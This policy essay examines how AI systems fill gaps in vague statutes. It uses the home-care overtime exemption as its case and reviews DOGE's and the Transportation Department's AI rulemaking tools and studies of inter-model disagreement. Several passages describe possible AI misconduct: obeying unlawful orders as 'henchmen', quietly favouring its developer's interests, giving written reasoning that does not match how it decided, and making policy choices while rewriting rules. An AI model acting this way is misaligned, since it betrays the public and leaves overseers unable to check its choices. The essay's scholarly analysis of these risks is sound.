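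An administration with a clear policy can also send mixed signals. By December 2025 the Department had proposed repealing the 2013 rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Yet Bloomberg Law's *DOL, Employer Spar on Authority for Overtime Exemption Rule* recounts how its lawyer went before the Sixth Circuit to defend the Department's power to make that rule. The Department won, and kept a $15 million judgment against Americare. It probably wanted to protect both the judgment and its power to choose, but an executor that simply followed orders would have to work out which position to treat as its instructions.

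An executor could instead try to infer what the Congress of 1974 would have wanted. Officials who wrote the first rule a year later, with the advantage of being close to the event, thought agencies should be exempt. Officials in 2013 relied on Congress's aim of covering more workers and concluded the opposite. Most professional caregivers worked in nursing homes in the 1970s, and probably few legislators imagined an agency hiring a woman to look after her own mother, with Medicaid paying. The best-supported inference is that Congress wanted the Secretary to decide, so the executor would still have to choose whether to exempt agencies.

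Keeping the existing practice would protect people who have planned around it, but more than one practice could count as the existing one. Agencies were exempt for almost forty years, the 2013 rule has denied them the exemption since 2015, and investigators have not applied that rule since July 2025. An unchanged rule can also have changing effects. The 1975 rule covered few professional caregivers at first and many more as care moved into people's homes, though nobody had decided that so many should go without overtime.

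Experts could help a great deal with the predictions, such as how many aides would quit without overtime, or how many hours of care families would lose if agencies had to pay it. Suppose they agreed that overtime would add $500 million a year to aides' wages and reduce clients' care by ten million hours. No further study could show whether that trade was worth making, so an executor that let the experts decide would be adopting their values as well as their estimates.

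Asking Congress respects the legislature most, but it assumes Congress will answer. The wording the Supreme Court interpreted in 2007 is still the law, so Congress has let both of the Department's opposite rules stand. A letter from a committee chair would not change the statute. An executor could reasonably refer a few large questions to Congress, but Congress has delegated far too many decisions to take them all back, and aides need to know their pay this week.

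Declining to act is also a policy choice. When the Department stopped enforcing the 2013 rule, it gave agencies that don't pay overtime an advantage over those that do, although workers can still sue on their own. If the Department had refused to define companionship services after 1974, employers and aides would have fought over the term in court, and judges would have made the policy.

A sensible designer would probably combine these rules. The executor might follow a lawful presidential instruction if there is one, keep the current regulation if there isn't, and report the problem to Congress either way. That would be predictable, but the Act contains no such ranking, so whoever ranks the rules makes part of the policy. Aides keep their right to overtime pay if existing regulations come before the President's wishes, but if the President comes first, they may lose it as soon as the Department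 completes a lawful repeal.

### Who gains from an obedient executor?

One view is that obedient AI would give elected leaders control of the government they are supposed to run. Officials interviewed by Bernstein and Rodríguez acknowledged that career staff can slow a policy they dislike, and no President can watch two million employees. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". People find this difficult, but an AI system with no convictions might not. The rule on overtime would then depend on an election rather than on who works in the Wage and Hour Division.

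The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls a presidency that AI has unified in this way the "unitary artificial executive." Whether such a presidency would be more democratic depends on what else limits the President. Large policies have long needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and Congress and the courts have been able to count on that as a check. Staff who obey every lawful order make a President more effective, but they also remove this check.

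The danger is greatest if the AI also obeys unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, calls such systems "AI henchmen" and argues that they could be much more willing than human employees to carry out illegal instructions. Lawsuits afterward may not deter this, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, including government, to refuse illegal actions. They think this is practical because current systems can already reason about ordinary legal language without anyone translating it into code. Future agents could also consult lawyers in hard cases.

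Requiring an AI system to follow the law would prevent some serious abuses. For example, the system should refuse if an official told it to investigate only home-care agencies whose owners had criticized the President. But the requirement would not settle the overtime question. Under current precedent, the Department may lawfully exempt agencies or exclude them from the exemption, so the system would write whichever rule it was told to write.

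Much also depends on which laws the system follows and whose interpretation of them it accepts. O'Keefe and colleagues' examples are core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An order to repeal the 2013 rule overnight, without public comment, would normally violate the APA but would not be a crime. Since February 2025, the lawyers an executive-branch system could consult have had to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations.

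Schmitz and Bryson argue that a civil service stays stable partly because its members have different moral views. Some question instructions or report wrongdoing, and they fill in vague legislation in different ways. They worry that an agency that replaces these people with AI systems that resemble one another may lose the ability to resist extreme policies, even when a legitimate government orders them.

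Supporters of presidential control can answer that nobody elected the officials who resist. This is persuasive for overtime, where both policies are defensible and a later administration can reverse the choice. It's less persuasive where the harm is permanent or nobody has standing to sue, because an official's reluctance may then be the only check left. Texas and Louisiana, for example, lacked standing when they sued over immigration arrests.

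Another worry is that the power would go to the companies that build the AI. If the President has no view on the 20 percent limit, the executor will still produce a number, which may depend on how the developer trained the executor. Schmitz and Bryson warn that such systems may favor the interests of their providers, and that governments increasingly buy general-purpose models from a small number of companies. A model that leans toward employers could affect every case in the Department, far more than one clerk with the same tendency could.

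This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it. A company might train its model to avoid controversy, and the model might then recommend keeping whatever rule is in force. The Secretary would see a well-argued draft and might not realize that a different model would have recommended something else. Schmitz and Bryson show that this could happen, but finding out how often it does takes experiments. They also argue that agencies can prevent AI from blurring responsibility by keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure that staff can check whether the systems work correctly.

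### Could a narrower statute leave nothing to decide?

Congress could leave less to interpretation by providing that only the household itself may claim the two exemptions. That would end the main dispute and stop the answer from changing with the presidency.

The executor would then have to decide whether an aide is an employee. The Department's rule on that question, published on November 23, 2026, takes effect in January 2027. McDonald (2026), in *A New Federal Rule Will Further Undercut Home Care Workers' Labor Rights*, argues that the rule will make it easier for home care agencies to misclassify aides as independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage or overtime. Congress could define "employee" more tightly as well, but the agencies would then adjust their contracts, and someone would have to decide whether the new contracts fell within the definition.

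Even short, firm wording can be read in more than one way. The statute's live-in exemption is 17 words long and contains no delegation, yet the Sixth Circuit's judges and Americare read it in three ways.

A statute that sets a number leaves much less to interpret. Congress set the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour, but that figure has not changed since 2009, despite years of rising prices. Precise statutes go out of date unless Congress can agree to update them, and the need for consensus is one reason its laws are vague to begin with. If Congress had written the 1975 rule into the Act, the Department could not have changed it when care moved from nursing homes into private houses. Officials would still have had to choose which agencies to investigate.

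Judges can also narrow what an agency decides. Bush wrote in his separate opinion that, without the 2007 precedent, he would have held that the power to define a term does not include the power to exclude a whole class of employers. He would also stop agencies from making binding rules under general clauses, such as the one that lets the Secretary prescribe "necessary rules" for the 1974 amendments. He argues, drawing on historical research by Thomas Merrill and Kathryn Watts, that such clauses originally let agencies only explain the law and set procedures, and that courts later stopped enforcing that limit.

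Bush thinks this would reduce "flip-flopping", and it probably would. It would also give the executor fewer policies to make. But the policy question would remain, because if the Department may not exclude agencies from the exemption, they don't have to pay overtime until Congress changes the law. Bush's approach therefore moves the decision to judges and makes it much harder to revise.

### Reasons and the final decision

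An executor that changed the rule would need to give reasons that satisfy the APA. The Sixth Circuit upheld the 2013 rule partly because the Department had acknowledged its change of course and documented how home care had developed. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, proposes similar duties for AI systems that help govern AI. Caputo thinks administrative law offers useful lessons because legislatures already rely on agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.

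The duty to give reasons might constrain an AI less than it constrains human staff. A language model can write a competent defense of a 10, 20 or 30 percent limit on care in a few minutes. Staff need months to build such a case, and that effort discourages them from choosing an option they can barely defend. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and its written reasoning will show why it made a decision, perhaps better than is possible with people. That depends on the written reasoning matching the process that produced the answer, which developers can't yet guarantee.

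Before today's AI systems existed, lawyers were already asking whether an agency may let a machine make decisions. Caputo lists Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017) among the works on whether agencies that use AI can satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection. The question is more pressing now that AI can draft rules as well as analyze data.

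The companionship exemption calls for "regulations of the Secretary", so a person has to adopt the rule. Caputo would let an AI research a technical threshold but suggests that an accountable person might still need to accept or reject it. If courts applied the Supreme Court's test for the private company that assists the FCC, the Secretary's legal power to reject the AI's draft would probably satisfy it, however brief the review.

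Caputo would also leave some especially important decisions mainly to humans. In home care, it is hard to say which decisions those are, because even a seemingly technical detail like the 20 percent limit can determine whether the minimum wage applies to a companion whom a family hires directly.

The Secretary's signature means little if the system has already summarized the public comments, selected the studies and removed the alternatives. Before asking for a draft, the Secretary could ask the system to list the choices the statute leaves open. For each choice, the system would have to give at least two lawful answers, such as a 10 or a 30 percent limit on care, with the likely effects on aides and clients. Choosing among them would take the Secretary time and reduce the speed that made the AI attractive.

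## How do AI systems fill gaps when given statutes or rules?

Federal agencies have used language models to pick out regulations to repeal and to draft new ones, and researchers have tested how the models apply vague rules. In both settings, the models settled questions that the text left open, and their answers depended heavily on the accompanying instructions. Most published evidence comes from models from 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

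### Choosing rules to delete

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until that May, built a tool to find regulations that the law does not require. According to Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US regulations*, the tool was supposed to analyze about 200,000 federal regulations and help eliminate half of them by January 2026. In a test at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, it made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks.

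Internal instructions and slides in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) show how the tool worked. For each regulatory section, the model received more than 8,000 words of instructions and the text of the statutes that the section cites as its authority. It answered YES or NO under the heading "Statutorily Required", explained its answer, and could mark single clauses for deletion. The slide on inputs lists only statutory text, so if a section's citations left out a relevant statute, the model might not receive the provision that supported the section.

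A yes-or-no test of whether a statute requires a rule works poorly for delegated power, because Congress authorizes many rules that it does not require. The Fair Labor Standards Act lets the Secretary of Labor define companionship services, but it requires neither the 1975 rule on home-care agencies nor the 2013 one. A tool applying this test could correctly return no in either year and recommend deleting whichever version was in force. The test also misses choices within required rules. EPA must have a soot standard, but a yes would not show whether the limit should be 9 micrograms or 11.

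Pacific Legal Foundation sorted rules more carefully than DOGE did for its database of 56,000 delegations. McLaughlin and Scacchi's *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* explains that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classed each regulation as mandated by its statute, authorized but not mandated, related but not clearly mandated or authorized, or unrelated. Much of an agency's discretion lies in rules that are authorized but not mandated, which DOGE's question grouped with rules that have no legal basis. The Foundation reports 94 percent accuracy for its model, which would leave roughly 3,400 errors if that rate held across the database.

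HUD also gave its staff nine criteria for judging whether to keep a regulation. By early June 2025, an official named Langmack was circulating the tool's spreadsheets at HUD (Langmack, 2025).

| Ground for deleting a regulation | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| 1. No clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Law |
| 2. Serious constitutional concerns | Law |
| 3. An unlawful delegation, with no guiding principle from Congress | Law |
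| 4. A major issue without clear authorization | Law, with no formula for "major" |
| 5. Costs to private parties that appear to outweigh public benefits | Fact and policy |
| 6. Harm to national interests such as innovation | Policy |
| 7. Undue burdens on small businesses | Policy |
| 8. Text that only repeats the statute | Drafting |
| 9. Classifications or different treatment based on race | Law and fact |

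The instructions base all nine criteria on *Loper Bright* and Executive Order 14219, which told agencies to find and repeal potentially unlawful regulations. *Loper Bright* supports the first criterion but not the fifth, sixth or seventh, which the instructions describe as matters of high-level policy. A housing statute may require safe apartments without specifying how much paperwork a landlord should have to complete to prove an apartment is safe. A model that applies the seventh criterion to that paperwork has to decide what counts as "undue".

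The first and eighth criteria also leave a rule little room, because it risks failing the first if it adds detail to the statute and fails the eighth if it adds none. The acceptable amount of detail depends on how strictly the model reads the statute. A slide headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" presumably addressed this, but HUD withheld its contents.

Agency staff could overrule the tool, and the slides promised them full control. According to The Daily Beast, a HUD spokesperson told reporters that the aim was not "to replace the judgement, discretion and expertise of staff". But HUD's instructions made deletion "the default case". Employees were supposed to write three or four sentences on why a section was essential if they wanted to keep it after the tool had marked it for deletion, but only one sentence to delete a section the tool would have kept.

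With hundreds of sections to review, that difference probably led some employees not to write, so that no one defended some regulations. According to the slides, the average work on each section would also fall from 30 hours to 1.2, which wouldn't leave much time to check the model's legal research.

One HUD employee reported that the tool misread complex language in several places and incorrectly flagged the drafters of a regulation as having misunderstood the law. The account doesn't include an error rate, and HUD has apparently not published how often its staff rejected the tool's findings. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because an employee might reject a correct legal finding for policy reasons or let a wrong one stand for lack of time.

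The White House said in July 2025 that it had approved no single plan. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, DOGE was still developing a larger version the following month that could also draft a proposed rule, analyze hundreds of thousands of comments and write the final rule. By the January 2026 target, far fewer rules had been repealed than planned.

Much of what the public knows comes from records requests. FedScoop reported that Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration's policies, sued four agencies in 2025 for documents on the use of AI in deregulation. The group's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* says the Department of Veterans Affairs has released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents. Guidance is easier to repeal than regulation because an agency can usually withdraw it without taking public comments.

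In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a similar AI review of the state's regulations and guidance to find text that conflicted with statutes, repeated other text or could be shorter. Looking for conflicts is a narrower task than DOGE's, because a rule doesn't conflict with a statute that permits but doesn't require it. Deciding what to shorten gives the model more discretion, because removing a qualification can change who has to comply.

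### Drafting rules in minutes

The Transportation Department planned to have an AI model write regulations, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported in January 2026. The department had shown more than 100 employees the month before how Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that the department did not need "a very good rule" on a given subject, only one that was "good enough".

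At the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule to the public. One employee recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing.

That omission matters a lot for judging what the department had automated. The presenter reportedly described most of the explanation around a rule as "word salad", but the APA requires that explanation to contain the agency's reasons. A prompt of a few keywords also doesn't specify whom to regulate or how strictly, so the model either fills in those choices as it writes or, as apparently happened here, produces reasons for a rule that nobody has yet chosen.

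The staff who objected were worried mainly about safety. The department's rules help keep airplanes in the air and gas pipelines from exploding, and some of the people who write them have decades of experience. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department's workforce of 57,000 had also shrunk by nearly 4,000 since January 2025, including a loss of more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the same tension across the government, with the administration cutting the workforce while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals. Having fewer experts makes faster drafting more attractive, but it also makes mistakes harder to catch.

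By January 2026 the Department of Transportation had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that it had not yet published. It does not appear to have identified any published rule as AI-drafted. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, therefore wants people who challenge rules to press for disclosure. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher 2026) sets out the legal case.

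Elsewhere, agencies have mostly used AI for narrower jobs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to analyze public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a summary of an August 2026 news report. Sorting comments can affect the policy. If the tool groups a hospital's technical objection with a thousand general complaints about cost, officials may never answer it, and a court may send the rule back. DOGE went further, telling staff in its slides to select which arguments "you believe should be in the Final Rule", although an agency has to answer the significant objections, including those it would rather leave out.

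### Five models, one rule

Pacific Legal Foundation compared several models on accuracy and cost before it chose Gemini. But neither DOGE nor the Transportation Department appears to have published a test of whether another model, or the same model with different instructions, would have reached the same results. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. It used principles for chatbots rather than statutes, but many of the principles are as open-ended as "appropriate", such as one that requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment".

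The researchers took 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had written for its Claude models and reworded them as rules. They then gave five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, on equality and on wanting only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85 percent of the conversations.

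These figures sound worse than they are, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement. Suppose each model independently departs from the usual yes-or-no answer in 13 percent of cases. The chance that all five agree is then about

0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

so the panel disagrees half the time even though each model gives the usual answer in 87 percent of cases. To reach 85 percent, each model would have to depart from it in nearly a third of cases, which is a lot for a rule that is supposed to guide behavior.

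He and colleagues also used a finer measure, called entropy. If a share *p* of the models finds that a response complies, and the rest find that it doesn't, the measure is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is zero when all five agree, about 0.72 when one dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers also tested how the models interpret rules by default. They told the models to read each rule either narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two instructions led to opposite answers, they checked which answer matched the one the model gave with neither instruction. All five models leaned toward broad readings on average, though by different amounts, and most leaned toward narrow readings of a few rules, including one against harming or offending non-Western cultures.

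An agency could therefore change how it applies a rule, without amending it, by switching from one of these models to another. Changing the model's instructions could have the same effect. DOGE instructed its model to look for regulations that went beyond the statute, which pushes toward narrow readings of what Congress authorized. A tool instructed to "carry out the purposes of the Act" might have kept many of the rules that DOGE's tool flagged.

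The researchers then tested whether instructions could make the models agree. They took the five rules with the most disagreement and tried 12 interpretive instructions, modeled on the ones judges use, on 5,000 conversations. The models disagreed most, or nearly so, without any instruction. Many different instructions improved agreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose the rules, because picking the cases where the uninstructed models disagreed most makes almost any instruction look better.

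He and colleagues also had a model rewrite vague rules until simulated interpreters with different approaches agreed more often. They compare this to an agency turning a statute into regulations. The comparison is apt, partly because the rewriting can also make policy choices, which should worry a legislature. If a rule requires action "promptly" and the model changes this to "within ten days", the interpreters will agree, but the model has set the deadline. It looked for wording that reduced disagreement, and "within sixty days" would have done that just as well.

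*Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by the linguist Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, tested models on the kind of question judges ask about what ordinary words cover. Changing only the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. A lawyer who asks a model once for the best reading of a statute may therefore get an answer that depends partly on how they asked.

### Where the priorities come from

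When a statute or rule doesn't settle a question, an AI model still has to rank the competing aims, and it learns much of that ranking in training. Developers often pay people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, then train the model on those choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the latitude these people have "alignment discretion". In its example, a user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and are having trouble breathing. The chatbot could send them straight to a doctor or try to calm them, and principles that favor both expert advice and less anxiety don't determine which answer is better.

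The study measured how people had implicitly ranked such principles in two widely used collections of comparisons. The people who made them had rarely written the ranking down, so a developer who publishes a list of principles has still not published how the model will weigh them against each other. But the comparisons were about chatbot answers, so they can't show which side a model would favor on overtime pay for home-care aides.

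### Consistent, accurate or legitimate

Consistency is the easiest of these qualities to measure, and He and colleagues measured little else. Their five models could all agree on a wrong answer. They could also all choose the same one of two lawful answers, and their agreement would hide the fact that the law left a choice. Still, an asylum applicant whose chances depend on which judge hears the case would gain something from a system that treated like cases alike, even if its standard was debatable.

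*Judge AI* (2025), by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with human judges. The model was given an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not, although it had influenced the judges. Prompts designed to make the model decide more like the judges failed.

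The model often disagreed with the judges, but it followed the precedents more closely than they did. Many people would prefer that adherence to precedent in a war crimes appeal, where the defendant's likability is irrelevant. It would be less attractive where Congress asked for judgment about a person's circumstances, as it did when it allowed shorter sentences for "extraordinary and compelling reasons." Low agreement could mean that either the model or the judges are missing something. Only the statute can show which, and it may not settle the question.

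A model's accuracy score cannot establish that it was entitled to decide. Ascher argues that an agency that only proofreads a model's output may fail its duties under the Administrative Procedure Act to consider the relevant factors, answer comments and keep an open mind. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested. They would apply to cases that the constitutional rule on private delegation probably doesn't cover. If courts accept them, officials may need to spend about as much time on judgment as they do now, so the 20-minute draft would mostly save them typing.

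The model may also have relied on a factor that Congress excluded. In *FAR from the APA*, a 2026 Notice & Comment post, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that an agency using a commercial model could rely on such a factor without knowing it. DOGE's tool ran mainly on Gemini, and under the usual procedure for buying commercial products, the government can't require a company to disclose how it trained its model. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate for that information.

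Knowing what a model read in training would help agencies, but probably less than they hope, because it doesn't reveal what affected a particular recommendation. An agency could learn more by testing the model. For instance, EPA is not allowed to consider cost when it sets the soot limit, so it could give the model the same scientific evidence with a high cost estimate and then a low one, and see whether the recommended limit changed.

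*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes building such tests into the law. An agency would keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluations and versions. Replacing the model would require a new public procedure if the change amounted to amending the rule. The five models' different leanings are a good argument for this requirement. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems. Auditing is limited, however, because an auditor can check whether a model summarized 500 comments correctly, but has no correct answer to compare with the model's judgment of how much risk from soot is acceptable.

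### The missing experiment

Caputo notes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact. Yet nobody appears to have published a test of a model carrying out a whole rulemaking under an open-ended standard. The experiments used short questions, and the DOGE tool reviewed rules that people had already written. Newer models would probably misread fewer statutes than the one at HUD, but no comparable study of this year's models shows whether they also differ less over words like "appropriate".

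The soot standard would make a good test of how AI systems fill statutory gaps. EPA took three years to change one number, processed about 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Researchers could give several current models the same scientific record and statutory text, and ask each to set a limit and give reasons. They could then repeat the test with the documents in a different order, or with a lawful instruction from the President to prefer the least strict limit that protects health.

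Science advisers who read the 2024 evidence recommended limits from 8 to 11 micrograms. If different models chose different limits within that range, an agency would know that choosing a vendor also meant choosing a policy. If every model picked 10 every time, the result would be consistent and quite possibly lawful, but picking 10 over 9 would still be a policy choice.
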